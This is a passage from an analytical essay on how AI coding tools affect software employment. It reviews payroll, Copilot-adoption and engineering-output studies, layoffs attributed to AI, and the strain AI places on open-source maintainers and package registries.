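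The tax change, which took effect in 2022, stopped American companies from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it. They had to spread domestic costs over five years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on programmers could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 despite having made no profit. This gave companies a strong reason to hire fewer programmers. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025, but the shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs continued to widen.

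Brynjolfsson and colleagues test the tax and over-hiring explanations by leaving out technology firms and, separately, computer occupations. The results barely change in either case. They also control for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, which moves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. (They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 rises on office work.)

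These tests show that employment has fallen among young people outside software too. But removing developers from the data can't show why companies hired fewer young developers. AI could explain the fall among young customer service workers, while over-hiring and taxes could explain much of the fall among young programmers.

Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation makes more difference. It halves the gap from 18 to 9 points, and in a second sample it shrinks the gap from 19 points to 6, which is no longer statistically significant. This may mean that something other than AI has harmed young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI may be best at what people learn in formal education, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect.

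Exposed occupations also did unusually well in the pandemic. Young people's employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, then fell by about 30. That left it about 17 points below its earlier relative position, so the fall was more than a correction of the pandemic boom. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes.

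The most serious doubt is whether ADP's clients are typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, where few developers work. They describe their findings as patterns rather than estimates of what AI caused.

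### What happened when firms bought Copilot

Raymond and Dillon avoid many of these problems with a natural experiment. They study 5,414 companies that employ 38% of American programmers and already paid GitHub to store and manage their code. Each company had a contract review date that was set before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023. Buying new software is slow in a large company, but easier when the lawyers, security staff and buyers are already meeting. A year after their review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still waiting for a review.

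Interest rates and tax rules affected both companies with early reviews and those with late ones, so they are unlikely to explain a difference between the two groups. In the year after the review, hiring of technical workers fell from about 55 per company per quarter to 51. About one company in five adopted Copilot because of its review. If those companies account for the whole difference, their hiring fell from 55 to 39, or 29%.

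Companies did not lay off more people, and the total number of technical staff did not measurably change in the first year. But if departures stayed the same, 16 fewer hires a quarter would mean 64 fewer technical workers after a year, or about 6% of the roughly 1,040 at the average company in the sample.

The cuts fell on beginners who write a lot of code. Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by roughly 40% at the companies that adopted AI because of their review, while hiring of experienced engineers held steady. The experienced engineers they hired had 1.3 more years of potential experience than before and were more likely to hold a master's degree or doctorate. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that companies were moving work to India, where hiring seemed to slow slightly more than at home.

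Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had none on the hiring of accountants and similar staff. This makes the study the best evidence so far that AI reduced hiring of young programmers. It also limits AI's share of the blame, because Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022 to the wider downturn. Their data end in June 2025 and mostly concern an assistant that completed code and answered questions, so they say little about coding agents. (Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

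### More code, but little more finished software

Chen and Stratton follow the work further, from writing code to finishing a product. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company that helps managers track engineering teams, and cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include saved code, completed tasks and calendar meetings. The data also record the use of the AI tools Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

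Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use difference-in-differences, with firms that hadn't adopted it yet, or never did, as the comparison group. They estimate the effects of assistants and agents separately:

| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (code submitted for review) | +5% | +23% |

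All three results for agents are statistically significant, but only the one for commits is significant for assistants.

To measure finished software, Chen and Stratton count completed tasks and projects in Jira, a program that teams use to plan their work. Both rose slightly, but the increases were not statistically significant. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%, far less than the 30% increase in code. The tasks did not get bigger either, judging by a model that predicts how long each would take an engineer.

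The extra code written with agents was held up in review, where another engineer checks it before release. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes. Suppose a team can write 100 updates a month and review 100. Agents let it write 130, but each review now takes 20% longer. Unless engineers switch from writing to reviewing, the team will finish only 83 updates a month.

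Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. For AI agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff. They can only rule out a fall of more than 13.8% in its number of engineers, so a firm could have cut one engineer in eight without the study detecting it.

The study also assumes that early adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as other firms. Chen and Stratton argue that approval and testing take some firms longer than others for reasons unrelated to their growth. But among GitHub's customers, companies that later adopted Copilot had grown faster in 2021 and slowed more sharply in 2022. If Jellyfish's clients were similar, the employment results could be too high or too low.

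*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds much larger gains in code among individual programmers, but a similar drop-off between writing code and releasing it. The study uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compares each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases. Chen and Stratton probably found smaller effects on code because they studied whole firms, where some engineers hardly use the tools.

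Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, even lower than the 0.5 in the earlier example of technology that can't easily replace people. If that figure applied to programming as a whole, even a weak response from buyers would increase employment. But the estimate reflects tools that still needed people to review and release the code, and the elasticity would rise if AI took over those stages.

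New apps have become more common since mid-2025, with the sharpest growth in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in the three months after release has not risen in any of the four marketplaces studied, and a growing share of new apps found hardly any users. People may need more time to discover them, or many of them may not be very good. The study leaves out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, which a large share of programmers work on.

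### The layoffs that companies blamed on AI

Several technology companies announced large layoffs in 2026 that they or the press linked to AI. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* examines three of them:

- Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI allowed smaller teams. The company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure, and a data scientist there reported "very limited gains in productivity".
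- Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April and mainly cited AI. An investor had been campaigning for lower costs, and the cuts included 150 jobs of many kinds in its augmented reality division, rather than programmers across the company.
- Intuit, which makes accounting software, cut 3,000 jobs in May and announced deals with two AI companies. Journalists connected the two, but its chief executive said the cuts had nothing to do with AI.

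Narayanan and Kapoor say that every story of AI-driven layoffs they examined turned out to be "AI washing", in which companies attribute cuts to AI because investors would rather hear about new technology than about money trouble. In one survey they cite, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI for this reason when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes.

Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to tick a box on their layoff notices if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, for 46 workers, or about 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 covered by notices in the state. This is good evidence against mass layoffs caused by AI, but it is weaker than the percentage suggests because companies report the cause themselves. A company that promotes its use of AI to investors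 may not want to tell a regulator that software replaced its staff.

Jobs can also disappear because of AI before AI is able to do them. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them after putting it to use. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows that executives believe the hype. They may be right, but those workers still lost their jobs because of AI, though employers may hire again if they discover the cuts were a mistake.

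Layoffs also don't capture most of the effect, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out. Both the payroll study and the Copilot study found that companies adjusted by hiring fewer people.

### Is this a Jevons effect?

More developers and higher productivity are what we would expect if cheaper programming were creating jobs. The fall in employment among young developers doesn't contradict this, because the Jevons paradox is about the total amount of programming work, not who does it. But the same figures fit at least two other explanations.

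One possible explanation is that AI has not yet saved much labour. Large companies were not slow to buy it, since 62% of those in Raymond and Dillon's sample had Copilot by mid-2025. But if firms that adopt agents finish at most 12% more software, programming has hardly become cheaper for them, and lower costs can have done little to raise demand through a Jevons effect. Programmers would then have kept their jobs because the tools left most of the work still to be done, much as Brooks argued in 1986.

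The other is demand from the AI boom itself. Companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, 130% more than the year before, according to AI Index figures that Pallás quotes. Much of that presumably went to chips and buildings, but some of it paid programmers. In May 2026, CompTIA counted 17,267 postings for AI engineers, which is 23% of the combined total for AI engineers and software developers if the two categories don't overlap. A start-up that hires engineers because investors funded its AI product would probably have hired them even if code had not become cheaper.

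Modest growth in outside demand, meaning demand from AI investment and everything else unrelated to the price of software, would change the conclusion. Before 2022, better tools held employment back only if outside demand grew by more than about 5.4% a year. With output growing at 8% a year and productivity at 6%, the threshold is only about 2%. The upper bound on te, the elasticity of demand multiplied by the share of the saving that reaches buyers, has fallen from 2.4 to about 1.3. If outside demand grew by 3% a year, te would be about 0.8, and the number of developers would have grown faster without the productivity gains.

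## Is AI adding to the shared stock of libraries or wearing it down?

Libraries made software cheaper because people kept writing them, repairing them and giving them away. *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* (Seldo, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 60% of open-source maintainers, the people who look after a project, did the work unpaid. Many of them benefited in other ways, such as through reputation, job offers, consulting work or customers for a paid product. Those benefits depend on other programmers knowing that the project exists and who runs it. When a coding agent picks and installs a package, the agent's user may never learn the package's name.

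If maintainers give up as a result, AI will be wearing down the shared stock of libraries that cut costs last time. AI agents rely on those libraries too, since they also build programs out of packages.

### Why sharing might stop paying

In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) build an economic model of this possibility. They use "vibe coding" broadly, for any project in which an AI agent selects and assembles the packages.

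In the model, a developer pays to write a program before knowing how good it will be. Most programs turn out mediocre and a few turn out excellent. The developer then decides whether to share the program. Sharing has a fixed cost C, which covers packaging, documentation and upkeep, and brings a reward R for each user. Good packages attract more users, so developers share only the programs above a certain quality. The number of shared packages, S, then follows a simple rule:

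S varies as R / C

Shared packages also make it cheaper to write new programs, so growth in the stock feeds further growth, and decline feeds further decline.

AI makes packages easier to use, which lowers the cost of writing new programs. But people who use a package through AI don't read its documentation, report its bugs or come across its maintainer's paid products, so the maintainer earns nothing from them. If 70% of use goes through AI, the average reward per user falls by 70%. Koren and colleagues calculate that the cost of writing a program falls by only about 12%, because existing software is only a third of what goes into a new program.

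Their formulas and preferred values give these results for 70% use of AI:

| | Only developers use AI | Users also go through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | unchanged | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The loss to users depends on the assumption that people switch more readily between using a package directly and using it through AI than between one package and another. If the opposite were true, developers would still share fewer packages, but the benefits of AI to users would more than make up for it.

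The stock of shared packages shrinks whenever the reward per user falls by a larger percentage than the cost of sharing. Koren and colleagues hold that cost fixed, so in their model any loss of reward shrinks the stock. This assumption is questionable because AI can write documentation and fix bugs. If AI also cut the cost of sharing by 70%, the number of shared packages would stay the same, but their average quality would fall by about a third because developers would have fewer programs to choose from.

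Maintainers could also find income that doesn't depend on attention. If 70% of use went through AI, about 84% of their income would have to come from sources such as grants and company contracts to keep developers writing as many programs as before. Alternatively, each person who uses a package through AI would have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers based on which packages the companies' agents load, much as Spotify pays musicians.

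The numbers are rough because Koren and colleagues found no estimate of how easily programmers substitute one package for another, so they borrowed one from a study of video games. They also left out companies that sell software to many customers and can charge for access directly.

### Three times as many new packages

So far the supply of new packages has grown. In *AI Has Taken Over Open Source*, Staltz (2026) counted npm packages by the month they were created, excluding those with fewer than 100 downloads a week. The monthly number rose from about 3,000 in mid-2025 to more than 10,000 in 2026. Staltz works at Socket, which sells tools that scan packages for malicious code, and he concludes that companies need such scanning.

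The filter matters because npm attracts many junk packages. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) logged 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, more than 99% of them on npm. Over half of the malicious packages abused the registry itself, for example through spam, and one campaign created more than 150,000 packages in a couple of days. But 100 downloads a week is a low threshold, since a few companies' build servers could reach it without any programmer choosing the package. Staltz acknowledges that some publishers may be gaming the count.

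He also looked for signs that AI had written the packages by checking for em dashes, which AI tools favour, in each package's README, the page that introduces it. Until January 2026, about 5% of new packages had one. By May about 30% did, and the number of new packages had risen from about 40,000 a month to about 100,000. So packages with an em dash made up roughly 28,000 of the 60,000 extra packages a month. AI may have written many of the others too, but this test can't detect them.

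This growth is hard to reconcile with the model's prediction that, while only developers use AI, they write more programs but share no more of them. AI may have made sharing easier as well. Or people may be publishing packages they don't intend to maintain, which avoids most of the work of sharing but leaves other programmers with code that nobody will repair.

Staltz's other evidence fits the model better. Google searches for React date pickers fell by about 80% between 2024 and 2026, while downloads of react-datepicker, the package in the hotel example, grew faster than before. Programmers seem to be using the package more without searching for it as often.

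### Why downloads don't count developers

Downloads from the large registries have also risen sharply. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central and sells package management tools, counted 9.8 trillion in 2025. It had estimated just over 6.6 trillion for 2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

| Registry | New packages in 2025 | Downloads in 2025 | Growth in downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 749,700 | 7.97 trillion | 65% |
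| Maven Central | 260,500 | 839 billion | 19% |
| PyPI | 214,800 | 805 billion | 51% |
| NuGet (for Microsoft's .NET) | 144,800 | 223 billion | 17% |

No count of programmers has grown nearly this fast. Glasswings' *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (2026) reports figures from Brian Fox, Sonatype's technology chief, showing that less than 1% of internet addresses account for 82% of the use of Maven Central. Fox adds that addresses "don't represent people" or even organisations any more, because cloud companies keep reassigning them. The 82% therefore shows that machines make most of the requests, but not that a handful of firms use most of the packages.

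Many of those requests fetch files that the company already has. In an interview with Open Source Security (2025), Fox described organisations that downloaded the same sets of 10,000 to 20,000 files half a million times a month on average, although files on Maven Central never change once published. The usual cause was a tool that didn't save copies. Fox expects agents to make this worse. He says the speed at which companies could hire people used to limit downloads in part, but a company can start 10,000 agents in five minutes, each fetching its own packages.

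The registries that serve this traffic run mainly on donated infrastructure, small paid teams and volunteers, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II*. Fox points out that donations spent on bandwidth can't go to maintainers, so heavier use can leave less money for the people who write the packages.

### Tailwind's users and Tailwind's income

Tailwind CSS, a free framework for styling web pages, had more users than ever while the company behind it lost most of its income. Tailwind Labs sold page templates and components for a one-time payment of a few hundred dollars, and programmers found out about them from the framework's documentation. On 7 January 2026, Willison (2026) reproduced a comment in which Adam Wathan, Tailwind's creator, said that 75% of the engineering team had lost their jobs the day before. Visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since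 early 2023, and revenue had fallen by close to 80%.

The layoffs affected three of the company's four engineers. In Tighten's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, Wathan explains that AI reduced sales in two ways. Programmers asked AI for designs they would once have bought, and they asked it questions instead of reading the documentation, so fewer of them heard about the products. Visits fell by 40% and revenue by 80%, so revenue per visit fell by about two-thirds. Koren and colleagues use Tailwind as an example, but their model covers only the lost attention, not AI's competition with the products.

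On the Startups for the Rest of Us episode *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, Wathan calls AI "a big part of the story" but also points to other causes. He says sales peaked in early 2023, when web developers were still discovering Tailwind and switching to it, and he thinks nearly all of them have heard of it by now. That is a problem for a business that needs a steady supply of new customers because it sells each one a single lifetime licence. Competing products had also appeared, some of them free.

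PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* (2026) reports that sponsors came forward within two days, including Google AI Studio and Lovable, whose AI products build software. Wathan later said that sponsorship covered the company's expenses, but he worried that it would be the first thing sponsors cut when money got tight. In September 2026 the team joined the e-commerce company Shopify, as Wathan announced in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*. By then, installations of the framework had passed 110 million a week. The framework remains open source and Shopify supports its maintainers, but the paid products are closed to new customers.

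Tailwind therefore survived by finding income that doesn't depend on attention, as the model requires. Most packages aren't important enough to a large company to be rescued like this, but some money does reach less prominent projects. According to *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (Miricioiu, 2026), Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, raised its yearly budget for maintainers and open-source foundations from $750,000 to $1 million. That would pay ten people $100,000 a year each.

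A survey cited by Koren and colleagues estimates that organisations together contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time. At $100,000 each, that would pay for 77,000 programmers, which is less than 5% of the number of software developers in the United States alone. So even if AI ended all paid work on open source, the direct loss of jobs would be small. The larger effect on jobs would come from changes in the cost of everyone else's software.

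### More contributions than maintainers can read

AI also makes it easy to send maintainers code or bug reports that take longer to check than to produce. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reported that AI had generated about 20% of the project's security reports in 2025 and that volunteers spent hours on flaws that didn't exist. According to 0x4d44's *An open and shut case?*, curl stopped paying rewards for such reports at the end of January 2026. The maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line contribution because, they said, AI-written code is more taxing to review than to write.

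Even useful contributions can contain more mistakes when AI helps write them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites an analysis by the company CodeRabbit of 470 open-source pull requests. Those written with AI had 10.83 problems each on average, compared with 6.45 for the rest. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* says that in many cases the time needed for reviews has risen faster than the number of maintainers.

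Some projects have responded by restricting contributions or refusing them altogether. That protects maintainers but may hurt beginners. Projects have marked easy tasks "good first issue" to welcome new programmers, but Staltz says the label now often attracts automated submissions. If projects stop offering these tasks, beginners will lose a way to show what they can do at a time when companies are already hiring fewer of them.

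### What it would mean for jobs

A smaller stock of libraries could mean more or fewer programming jobs, depending on how strongly demand for software responds to its price. If abandoned packages raised the labour in each program by 20%, employment would fall by about 9% with a price elasticity of demand of 1.5 but rise by nearly 10% with an elasticity of 0.5. People who believe that libraries created jobs by making software cheaper should therefore expect employment to fall if libraries are lost, while people who think libraries held employment back should expect it to rise.

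The stock may not shrink if AI helps maintainers more than it burdens them. GitHub reports that maintainers use it to sort bug reports, spot duplicates and label issues. 0x4d44, a developer who has published four major projects and several smaller packages in six months, says that a lone maintainer can now do far more than before. Maintainers can also find it quicker to have their own AI fix a bug than to review a stranger's fix. This would preserve the saving from libraries, but fewer people would work on each one. Any new jobs would have to come from the companies that use the libraries, which would add them only if demand for their software is elastic enough.

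Seldo, who spent five years at npm, gives another reason to expect new packages to keep coming. Developers write software "the way singers sing", whether or not anyone pays attention. Most maintainers were already unpaid, and when one burns out, another usually takes over. But Seldo also thinks maintaining a popular package has become much more demanding and is still unpaid. Writing a package is the enjoyable part, so a surge in new ones is poor evidence that anyone will maintain the old ones. A new package also doesn't create a job by itself, especially if an agent wrote most of it.

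Programmers may also need fewer libraries. An agent can write left-pad's eleven lines on request, and 0x4d44 asks why anyone would bother with a small package when AI can produce exactly what they need. If programmers do need fewer, the number of packages could fall without making software more expensive. The growing use of react-datepicker suggests that agents still install packages of its size, even though they could write a calendar themselves.

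Replacing shared packages with private code could create some work. When thousands of companies use the same calendar package, one maintainer can fix a bug for all of them. If 5,000 companies each have their own and spend an hour a year repairing it, that is 5,000 hours, or two to three full-time jobs. Programmers would get that work only if companies didn't give it to AI agents. Large packages such as OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, are harder to replace because they have had decades of testing. They still need expert maintainers, although 0x4d44 thinks their maintenance may eventually be automated too.
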